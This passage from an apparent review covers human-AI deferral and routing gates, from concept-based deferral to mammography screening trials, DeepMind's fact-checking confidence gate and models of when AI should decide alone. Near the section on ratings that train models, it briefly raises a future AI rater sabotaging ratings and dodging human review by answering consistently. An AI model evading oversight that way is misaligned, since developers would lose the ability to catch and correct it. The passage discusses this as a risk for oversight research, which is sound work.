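$$P(\text{only the person right})>P(\text{AI right})$$

Adding the share that both get right to each side and rearranging gives

$$P(\text{person right})-P(\text{AI right})>P(\text{both right})$$

The rule therefore in effect penalizes each human answer by the share of cases that both the human and the AI get right, which is 0.50 in the example. The designer's own penalty is added to this.

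With two classes, a classifier that makes the best use of its inputs is right at least half the time in every group of cases, since it could otherwise do better by giving the opposite answer. AI-only then always gets at least half of the labels, so no other mode can get more. DeCoDe's gate did use people on Derm7pt, so either the classifier did not make the best use of its inputs on some groups or the gate's training departed from the hard rule.

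Soft targets, which give every mode a share of the credit for each case, don't automatically solve the problem. Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right and *h* the person's, and assume their errors are independent. A softened version of the same rule gives AI-only mode a share of *a*, deferral (1 − *a*)*h* and joint mode (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). Joint mode then gets more than deferral only if *h* is below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing on a two-class task. Basing joint mode's share on how often the combiner is right fixes this. The CL2DC system of Zhang and colleagues does so in effect, because its loss weighs the combiner's errors against those of the classifier and the experts.

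### Testing DeCoDe's claims

He and colleagues tested DeCoDe on Derm7pt and on photographs of birds (CUB) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). They simulated the people, with 10% to 50% of their labels wrong. The table shows the underlying concept model's accuracy without human help.

| Collection | Concepts right | Labels right |
|---|---:|---:|
| CUB, birds | 96.9% | 80.9% |
| Derm7pt, skin lesions | 80.9% | 78.9% |
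| CelebA, faces | 90.7% | 35.3% |

High concept accuracy can be less impressive than it looks. Researchers often use 112 concepts for CUB, and a model with 96.9% accuracy would get about three or four of them wrong for each bird. A model can also score well on a rare concept by always predicting that it is absent.

DeCoDe generally did better than earlier deferral methods, and its lead tended to grow when the simulated people were less reliable. It was slightly behind one competitor on CUB when the labels were most reliable and people handled few cases. A version of DeCoDe without joint mode did reasonably well with little human involvement but became much worse as the human labels got noisier. This supports having a combiner, which can overrule a bad label, though it doesn't show that the gate chose joint mode on the right cases.

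On CelebA, DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving at every noise level as people took part in more cases. He and colleagues present the low label accuracy as a strength, saying it shows that DeCoDe detects insufficient concepts and defers to people. The result is weak evidence for that, because if a classifier is right on 35.3% of faces and a person on at least 50%, sending randomly chosen faces to the person also raises accuracy. To show that the gate detects insufficient concepts, the researchers would have to compare it with random routing at the same level of human involvement.

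In the noisiest Derm7pt test, the human labels are wrong half the time on a two-class task, so they contain no information. He and colleagues nevertheless describe growing gains from human participation at medium and high noise. If these are gains over competitors that got worse, DeCoDe may have learned to ignore the labels. If they are gains over the AI alone, the labels can't have produced them, and the combiner may instead have corrected the classifier's recurring mistakes, as LECODU's probably does.

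He and colleagues also compared the concept gate with one that receives the image, using CUB and simulated people who were right 70% of the time. The image gate was slightly better with little human involvement, and the concept gate was better and more stable as involvement grew, so readable inputs don't necessarily lower accuracy. The concepts are computed from the image and can't contain more information than it does, so the concept gate's advantage probably comes from having a simpler input to learn from. Random human errors also make the gate's task easier, as in the FairHAI tests.

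To explain the gate's choices, He and colleagues averaged the concept scores of the cases in each mode. AI-only cases scored high on concepts that distinguish the classes, while cases involving people scored high on concepts that are easy to see. These averages describe the cases in each mode but don't show why the gate assigned them to it. A gate that used only wing colour would also produce different averages for beak shape if birds with certain wing colours tend to have certain beaks.

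DeCoDe also lets people edit concepts. In a forward intervention, someone replaces a concept's score with a typical high or low value, which may change the label. If concepts exclude each other, as different wing colours do, the system changes the whole group. Because the gate uses the same scores, an edit can in principle also change the mode. In backward rectification, the system receives the correct label and revises the concepts that don't fit it.

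He and colleagues illustrate both kinds of edit with example images. A forward edit requires a person to examine the case, which AI-only mode is meant to avoid. Backward rectification requires the correct label, which is unknown when the system is in use unless a person supplies it. He and colleagues ran no user study, so they did not test whether people can spot a wrong concept or whether reading the scores would help them understand the routing.

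### Asking a person about a single concept

Pugnana, Massidda and their colleagues describe a model that can defer any of the concepts, the final label, or both to a person. Each concept has its own predictor with the outputs "yes", "no" and "defer". If the model defers a concept, the second network uses the person's answer when it predicts the label. For example, a person can answer four questions about a bird's feathers while the AI predicts the label. This divides the work more finely than a choice between AI-only, human-only and joint decisions.

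The training loss is the sum of a deferral loss for each concept and one for the label, using the same kind of surrogate as Mozannar and Sontag. Pugnana and colleagues prove that this sum is consistent if the predictors share no adjustable parameters and the concept and label networks train separately. This setup also prevents leakage. In practice, they train a shared image network, then freeze it and train the separate predictors on its output.

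Deferring to people can make up for missing concepts. On CIFAR-10 photographs, 16 concepts were not enough to separate deer from cats. With no penalty for human answers, the full model classified 98.4% of photographs correctly, against 91.9% if it could defer only labels and 90.7% if it could defer only concepts. An ordinary network with the option to defer reached 94.7%. With a high penalty, the models rarely deferred to people, and the full model fell to 82.9% while the ordinary network scored 87.8%. Using readable concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about five points here when almost no human help was available.

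At its best setting, the full model supplied the label itself for about 82% of the photographs, but this figure doesn't count human answers about concepts. The simulated person in that test answered every concept question correctly. On CUB, where the simulated concept answers contained errors, letting the model defer concepts to the person did not significantly improve label accuracy.

One CUB example shows what such a system can explain. For a photograph of a sparrow, the model referred 5 of the 112 concepts to a person. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was barely visible, and its bill was not clearly cone-shaped. The person's answers changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

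A birdwatcher could act on a request like this, because it concerns specific parts of the bird. But the model only identified which concepts needed human input. The researchers supplied the reasons, such as grass being in the way, by looking at the photograph. The example also doesn't explain why the model would defer a label, because here the model gave the label itself. Pugnana and colleagues suggest that future work could use logical rules to connect the concepts to the decision to defer.

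Their system also has the same penalty for a concept as for a label, though they expect concepts to be easier to correct. If a dermatologist has to open and study the photograph anyway, answering one question about it may take almost as long as making a diagnosis. Answering four more questions about the same photograph may then take very little time, so a penalty for each answer would discourage those questions too much.

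### Rules that a person can read

A decision tree is a readable series of questions, such as whether a mole is larger than 6 millimetres, with an answer at the end of each path. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) lets some paths end in "defer" instead, which passes the case to another tree. Cases that every tree defers go to an unreadable model. Anyone can follow the questions that led to a deferral. If a tree is provably optimal, replacing one of its deferrals with a readable prediction is also guaranteed to make the training objective worse.

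The same structure could pass cases to a person, but researchers would need that person's answers to train it, and the guarantee would cover only the training data. A readable path also doesn't explain why the cases that follow it are hard.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) teach people rules for deciding whether to ignore the AI, use its answer or collaborate with it on each case, although they left collaboration for future work. Their method, IntegrAI, starts from records of how people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people should have relied on the AI more or less than they did. Each group must be neither too small nor too large, and following its rule must improve on what people already do.

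A language model then describes the group in words. IntegrAI looks for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that fit it poorly. The language model then revises the description. For one group of road photographs, the first description mentioned highways at night in various weather. After IntegrAI found a similar photograph of a busy city street, the language model changed the description to clear, uncongested highways at night.

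The descriptions can be fluent even if the groups are wrong. In a test with simulated people and models, the researchers compared the groups that IntegrAI found with the known true groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. The rules may still improve decisions, since a group can be useful without matching a true one, but they describe poorly where each party is strong.

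User studies tested whether the rules helped. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs, with about 50 participants in each condition. People alone were right 78.5% of the time, the AI alone 79.0%, and people with the AI 77.2%. Lessons that taught the rules with examples and feedback raised the accuracy of people with the AI to 82.6%, a statistically significant gain. With simpler lessons, which used another method's groups and left out the descriptions, accuracy was 80.4%. The two kinds of lesson differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the study doesn't show whether the written rules added anything to practice with feedback.

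Showing the relevant rule beside each photograph worked less well. People who had taken the lessons scored 79.9% with these recommendations and 82.6% without them, and they took longer to decide. In the second study, people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that was about 20 points more accurate than they were. Lessons made no difference. Among people who had no lessons, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8% with recommendations, though the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The recommendations also added about six seconds per question, since people had to read one with every case instead of taking a lesson once.

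These rules leave every decision with a person, so coverage is zero. A designer could let the rules assign cases automatically, but the groups would then need to match the real strengths of people and models much more closely.

### Shared rules for the person and the gate

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* proposes a framework in which experts can write the routing rules themselves. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logic. The framework keeps a shared store of facts and rules that both people and AI components can use, and that people can change at any time. One gate, the ante hoc delegator, assigns a case before the AI has worked on it. Another, the post hoc delegator, examines the AI's output and decides whether a person should review it.

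The framework's first illustration is a partly self-driving car. One rule transfers control to the AI if the driver's fatigue is above a limit:

$$\text{Fatigue}(X)\land X>\text{limit}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{AI control}$$

One rule gives control to the car if the driver is tired, and a second gives control to the driver if the car's vision system is faulty. Because the rules are readable, a person can see that they conflict when both conditions hold, and can add a third rule, such as stopping the car. A neural gate might contain the same conflict without anyone noticing. However, the rules are only as reliable as their inputs. If a network misjudges fatigue from the driver's eyes, the gate can make a bad decision even though the rule correctly explains how it was made.

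In the second illustration, an AI ranks security alerts by urgency, and the post hoc gate decides which rankings an analyst should check. The gate's rules could depend on how much the AI knows about a kind of attack and on the analyst's expertise and workload. People could change the routing directly by editing a rule when a new threat appears or colleagues are away.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* presents a design without experiments, so there is no evidence yet that such gates route cases well. It also lists practical obstacles. Experts have to write and maintain the rules, which is slow, and different networks represent terms like "fatigue" in different ways. If training only penalizes the gate for breaking a rule, the gate may still break it in use. A hard constraint prevents this, but it applies the rule even in situations the rule's author never considered.

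### Do readable reasons help people?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that people working with a concept model could outperform both people working alone and people using an AI that gave no concepts. This happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts, and actively interacted with the model, for example by correcting its concepts.

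These conditions are hard to meet together when a gate chooses the cases. The cases it sends to people are mostly difficult, which satisfies the first condition, but they are often difficult because their concepts are hard to make out, like the back of the sparrow in the grass. The studies also tested reasons for a label rather than reasons for routing. A routing reason such as "the AI is unreliable on birds with hidden backs" doesn't help anyone name the bird.

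People can also benefit from routing without knowing its reasons. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI delegated cases to people. Their performance and satisfaction improved whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes another large experiment, in which Noti and Chen used a gate for assisted decisions about defendants awaiting trial. People first estimated the risk themselves, and the gate showed them the algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

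Accuracy is therefore a weak argument for readable gates so far. A stronger argument is that people can find and correct a bad routing policy. For example, a hospital could notice that a gate never sends moles with faint streaks to dermatologists, and change that. To test this benefit, researchers could plant a fault in a gate and measure how often staff find it when they are shown the gate's concepts or rules and when they are not.

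## Routing in medical screening and in checking AI output, 2023 to 2026

Studies of practising radiologists and paid raters mostly use much simpler gates than LECODU or CL2DC. These gates compare the AI's score or confidence with one or two thresholds. Many of the medical results come from replays, in which researchers take past cases with stored human readings and calculate what would have happened if a gate had chosen who decided. A replay can cover tens of thousands of patients cheaply but, like the earlier tests on pathologists' stored labels, it can't show how people would react to a gate.

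Most of these cases come from breast screening, in which radiologists examine X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms and recall some of the women for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer who are recalled, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not. Accuracy is nearly useless here because cancer is rare. If 1.6% of the women have cancer, a radiologist who recalls nobody is right 98.4% of the time.

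### Learning from the AI's score when to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a gate that chooses between AI-only and human-only decisions. Regulations and property rights often prevent a hospital from changing a diagnostic AI, so CoDoC leaves the AI as it is and uses only its score. To train the gate, a hospital needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

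Suppose the AI recalls every woman who scores above 0.5, and that 100 past cases, ten of them cancers, scored close to 0.6. The AI recalls all 100, so it finds all ten cancers and raises 90 false alarms. The radiologists found eight of the cancers and raised ten false alarms. Deferring to the radiologists at this score therefore misses two cancers and avoids 80 false alarms. The designer chooses how to weigh sensitivity against specificity, and CoDoC defers at every score where the clinicians do better on that weighting.

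With few cancers in the records, many thresholds can look equally good, and some will fail on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Compared with a plain search for the best thresholds, this made almost no difference on large datasets, but it helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main replay used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle the case. In the two CoDoC rows below, deferred cases go to this whole process.

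| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, the number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. False alarms fell by about a fifth according to these figures, though the paper's summary gives 25%. The second setting is less clearly an improvement, because for every 1,000 women it finds about 0.5 more cancers but raises about ten more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse because the drop is within a margin they chose.

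An AI that was less accurate than radiologists could still be useful. On the American dataset with few cancers, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, while radiologists reached 96.7% and 84.5%. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9%, with radiologists reading fewer than half the cases.

When the AI was strong, routing some cases to a human sometimes brought no improvement. Dvijotham and colleagues tested this on past chest X-rays from Bangladesh, which help clinics decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. All five commercial AIs were better than the radiologists. Deferring some cases to a radiologist raised specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not improve the two strongest.

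To test whether a better gate could have helped those two, the researchers let the rule defer in up to ten separate score ranges and trained it directly on the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this rule hardly improved on the AI alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before it installs a gate. The check covers only gates that use the score alone, because a gate that also receives the image might separate cases that have the same score.

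### Where to place an AI among mammogram readers

A gate can also use two thresholds. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated such a design in 2022 on German data. The AI decides the cases with very low or very high scores, and radiologists decide the rest. Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria later compared this "band-pass" design with four others by replaying 149,105 screening visits. Two radiologists there normally read each mammogram independently, and a third decides if they disagree.

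| Pathway | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usual practice | Two people, and a third if they disagree | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI alone | The AI | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| Reader replacement | The AI and one person, and another person if they disagree | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| Band-pass | The AI for very low and very high scores, usual practice for the rest | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
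| Triage | One person for low scores, usual practice for high ones | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

In the fifth pathway, a single radiologist gets the AI's advice. Even if the radiologist accepted half of the AI's correct objections and none of its wrong ones, sensitivity would reach only 74.6%.

Of the five, only band-pass uses a gate to choose between AI-only and human-only mode. Reader replacement has no gate and closely resembles the confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues. In triage, the gate sets how many people read each image, and coverage is zero because at least one person always reads it.

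The band-pass figures are easier to trust than those for reader replacement because they use only decisions that radiologists actually made. Reader replacement creates new disagreements between a person and the AI, which no third radiologist ever settled. The researchers had to simulate the third reader's decisions at random, with a 97.5% chance of being right for a woman with cancer and a 56.3% chance for a healthy woman. Real third readers were right at those rates when two people had disagreed, but they may do better or worse when the disagreement is with an AI.

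The researchers also simulated readers who changed their answers to agree with the AI. In reader replacement, the third reader could follow the AI in up to about 30% of their disagreements, even when it was wrong, before sensitivity fell below that of usual practice. Triage depended much more on how readers used the AI, which a replay can't determine. It matched usual practice if readers let the AI correct about 15% of the decisions on which they disagreed with it, but its sensitivity fell to about 73% if they often followed the AI's mistakes.

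### A live trial of triage in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested triage on women attending screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each mammogram in the first group from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the mammograms at each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI flagged the top 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

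Every reading in the AI group was also an assisted decision, because the radiologists saw the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the image without the AI's marks and then switched on the marks to see suspicious areas. The AI never decided a case alone. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, the clinic went back to standard reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the group without AI. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, and the share of false alarms was about the same. Human readings were 44% lower with AI, at 61,248 compared with 109,692.

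A screening programme must also be judged by the cancers it misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI. Interval cancers are those found after a clear result and before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work, and the result is within that limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

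The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading because it depends on how many cancers come to light. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years under standard reading. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report some grounds for optimism, since most of the extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should show whether the AI group then has fewer cancers.

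In the Australian replay, triage also gave about 90% of the mammograms to a single reader, but it found fewer cancers than usual practice, while the Swedish trial found more. The two studies used different AIs and different kinds of double reading, but the most obvious difference is that the Swedish radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks. Removing a second reader can't by itself help radiologists find cancers, so the AI's help must have more than made up for that. The trial didn't compare the scores and marks in separate groups, so it can't show how much each helped. It also took place in one region, with one AI and mostly experienced radiologists, as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes.

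Reader replacement has also been tested live. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The confidence interval ran from 0% to 9%, which shows that the pair was no worse but not whether it was better. The band-pass design, which saved the most work among the Australian pathways that still used radiologists, would need a live trial in which no radiologist looks at most of the images.

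### Checking facts in AI answers

Companies that build language models also need many human judgements, for example on whether a model's statements are true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a confidence gate on this task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The raters in the experiments came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had no special training in the task.

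The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the several raters who saw each sentence was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for this vote, which is still below the AI.) The gate kept a sentence for the AI if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the raters' majority vote. This sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. The accuracy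 identity gives the result for the whole system:

$$0.877+\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605)=0.893$$

This matches the 89.3% in the experiment. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they corrected about 30 more of these sentences than they got wrong.

In a later round, raters could also see the web pages the AI had found and the quotations it had selected. Their majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences:

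$$0.877+\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.845-0.605)=0.912$$

The experiment gave 91.3%, and rounding probably explains the difference. Both results are better than the AI's alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually add little when the AI is stronger than they are. The gate avoids this by sending people only the sentences on which they outperform the AI.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because accuracy was near its highest there on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure the gain, so part of that gain may be luck. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which suggests that the gate would still help on new sentences, but perhaps by less than 1.6 points. Choosing the threshold on half the sentences and measuring accuracy on the other half would have avoided the problem, which Jain and colleagues list as a key limitation.

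### Which kinds of help misled raters

Before that later round, the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of raters for each. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences. The final figure in the last row follows from the other two and is not in the paper.

| Help | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
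| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. On sentences where the AI is right only 60% of the time, the two effects nearly cancel out. The harm came from over-reliance, meaning that raters gave wrong answers they would have avoided without help. Over-reliance also appeared when raters saw only the verdict and the AI's confidence, but the verdict alone caused no statistically significant over-reliance.

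Search results with selected quotations were the only help that raised accuracy significantly. The AI often drew the wrong conclusion about these sentences, but the pages it found still helped raters reach their own. Search results without the quotations made no clear difference, and neither did a "debate", in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. A bonus for accurate work did not reduce over-reliance.

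Agarwal and colleagues found that assistance added almost nothing to deferral in their own fact-checking study. This may be partly because they showed people the AI's probability, which contains little information on uncertain cases. A quotation from a reliable source can settle a question even when the AI is unsure.

### How practice removed the benefit

The researchers later ran a third wave with the same pool of raters, many of whom now had experience with the task. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they reached 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence lowered accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%.

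The gate still worked. The whole system was right on 90.3% of the sentences with unaided raters, 90.5% when raters saw the search results and quotations, and 88.9% when they saw everything. Practice may not explain the whole improvement, because raters who stay with a task may also differ from those who leave.

These results also cast doubt on the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first wave, but the 91.3% came from a round open to people who had taken part before. In that round, individual raters with help were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, only one point more than the 74.1% that practised raters later reached without help. The separate groups in the table give the fairest estimate of what the help adds, which is 6 points for an individual rater. If a majority vote also gained 6 points, the system would gain about 0.9 points, less than half of the reported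 rise.

### Ratings that train and test other models

Developers use ratings like these to train and evaluate language models. If raters approve false statements, training rewards the model for making them, and tests overstate how truthful it is. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" to mean that AI helps people supervise AI, including systems that may become more capable than their supervisors.

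Many ratings record which of two answers a person prefers, and a gate can route these preference labels in the same way. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on human preferences. That is true of a person's own preferences, but one rater can be wrong about what most users would prefer, which is often what a developer wants to know. Suppose an AI rater agrees with the majority of a large panel on 75 of 100 pairs of answers. On the 30 pairs where it is least confident, it agrees with the majority on 15, and a single human rater agrees on 18. Sending those 30 pairs to the human rater raises total agreement from 75 to 78. To test this on a real task, a developer needs the panel's answers on at least a sample of pairs, because there is no other correct label to check against.

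A confidence gate can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. Because the other 125 never reached a rater, even perfect raters would have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%. In the version that scored 91.3%, confident AI errors made up about three quarters of the remaining mistakes.

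Such errors are especially harmful in training. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but an AI rater may accept the same false claim every time. If it relies on a popular website that is wrong, all 50 of its runs may agree, and the gate will treat the verdict as safe. A model in training then gets a good rating whenever it repeats the claim, and learns to repeat it more often. Jain and colleagues also warn that a future AI rater might sabotage its ratings. With a gate like this one, it could avoid human review by being consistent.

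Sending more sentences to the same raters would not solve the problem. The figures for the whole set imply that the raters' majority vote was right on 82 to 87% of the confident sentences, compared with 92% for the AI, so most of the changes they made would have been for the worse. A developer could instead ask trained fact-checkers to review a random sample of the confident verdicts. At the error rate in this experiment, they would find about eight mistakes in 100 verdicts, which might be enough to reveal a common cause.

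*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) tested the AI version from the Swedish trial on Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If it had cleared every mammogram with a lower score, it would have missed about one in eight of those cancers. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of them. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. Deferring more of those cases to people might find a few more, but many of these cancers may not have been visible when the image was taken.

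## How the best mode shifts as models improve and people change, 2025 to 2026

Nearly all the gates described so far are trained once, on one model and on records of how particular people answered, and both go out of date. Developers may replace a model within months, while people gain experience, get tired and change jobs. In the fact-checking study, raters improved so much with practice that help which had raised their accuracy no longer made a clear difference. So the best mode for a case can change even if the case stays the same.

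### When the person and the AI share evidence

Amin and colleagues use their definition of extra value, described earlier, to work out how the best mode changes as an AI improves. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and the loss is the squared error. Both draw on the same pool of equally reliable clues, each equal to the true value plus an independent random error. The person's judgement *H* is the average of the person's clues, and the AI's judgement *A* is the average of the AI's clues. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has.

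Each judgement's strength is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error and is proportional to the number of clues. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precisions of the human's and the AI's judgements, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what everyone knows in advance.

People often treat two opinions as independent when both rest partly on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. A person who makes it weights each judgement by its precision, giving $\tau_H/T$ to their own and $\tau_A/T$ to the AI's, where $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. If the judgements really were independent, the expected loss would be 1/*T*. But an error in a shared clue pushes both judgements in the same direction. This adds twice the product of the two weights and the covariance, which is $\lambda/\tau_H$:

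$$L_{\text{assisted}}=\frac1T+2\cdot\frac{\tau_H}{T}\cdot\frac{\tau_A}{T}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\tau_H}=\frac1T+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The person alone has a loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI alone has a loss of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$.

Suppose a doctor has 20 clues and the AI has 10, of which the doctor already has 7. If prior knowledge is worth another 20 clues, we can scale the precisions to $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$ and $\tau_A=0.5$, with λ = 0.7. The doctor's loss alone is 0.500. With the AI's estimate, *T* is 2.5 and the loss is 0.400 + 0.112 = 0.512, so the advice makes the doctor slightly worse.

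The advice does contain something new. An ideal reasoner would remove the part of the AI's estimate that the doctor already knows, which leaves new information with a precision of

$$\tilde\tau=\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1/\tau_A-\lambda^2/\tau_H}=\frac{0.09}{1.51}=0.0596$$

The loss would then be 1/(2 + 0.0596) = 0.486. The AI's information could therefore reduce the doctor's loss by 0.500 − 0.486 = 0.014, but using it badly adds 0.512 − 0.486 = 0.026. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and a family of similar losses, the effect of assistance always equals the reduction in loss that the AI's extra information makes possible minus the loss added by using it imperfectly.

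In the example, the doctor gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.20, about twice the ideal weight.

### Three patterns as the AI improves

An AI that draws more clues from the same sources will keep finding, at about the same rate, clues the person already has. Amin and colleagues therefore treat λ as a property of the task and AI progress as a rise in $\tau_A$. The table shows which option has the lowest loss when $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$. The numbers in the last three columns give the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

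| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI advice is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 0.7 | below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.06 | above 1.06 |
| 0.9 | below 1.00 | never | above 1.00 |

When the overlap λ is below 0.5, most of the AI's clues are new to the person, so even a weak AI helps. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm, a stronger one helps, and a still stronger one does better alone. At high overlap, advice is never the best option, and the stronger of the person and the AI does best alone. The boundary between intermediate and high overlap is $\tfrac12+\tau_H/\big(2(\tau_0+\tau_H)\big)$, or 0.75 here.

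AI-only is the best mode in the last column of every row. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

That conclusion requires the AI to reach the threshold, and its sources may not contain enough evidence for that. Suppose 8 of the doctor's 20 clues come from the patient's records and 12 from examining the patient, and the records hold 20 clues in all. An AI that has extracted everything from the records has evidence as strong as the doctor's, with an overlap of 8/20 = 0.4. It is then at 1.00 in the first row of the table and can't get to 1.71 by reading the records better. The doctor with advice remains the best option, with a loss of 0.422 against 0.500 for either alone. To pass the threshold, the AI would need a new source, such as a camera in the examination room, which could also change the overlap.

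People in the model also know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and their only mistake is to ignore the overlap. Real people may also give the AI too little weight, as the radiologists mentioned earlier did, and the two mistakes can partly cancel out. In the example, a doctor who gave the AI's estimate half the weight would be close to the ideal. On the other hand, the model leaves out the doctor's time, and including it would make automation worthwhile sooner.

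With fusion, only the combiner can make this mistake, as the confusion-matrix rule does when it counts shared evidence twice. A combiner trained on joint records can learn the right weights.

Even then, the person contributes less as the AI improves. With an overlap of 0.4, adding the person's judgement lowers the AI's loss by 0.21 when the AI's evidence is half as strong as the person's, by 0.09 when they are equal, and by 0.02 when the AI's is 1.7 times as strong. At 2.5 times, the AI has every clue the person has, so asking the person doesn't lower the loss at all. If each human answer adds a penalty of 0.05 to the loss, the gate should stop asking when the AI's evidence is somewhere between 1.0 and 1.7 times as strong as the person's.

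### People the system has never met

A combiner that has learned one group's mistakes may not work well for other people. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) reduces the work of adapting to new people by sorting them into profiles. It builds the profiles by grouping people in the training data who make similar mistakes. For each profile, it estimates a confusion matrix, generates extra labels with the same kinds of mistakes, and trains a separate fusion model on those labels.

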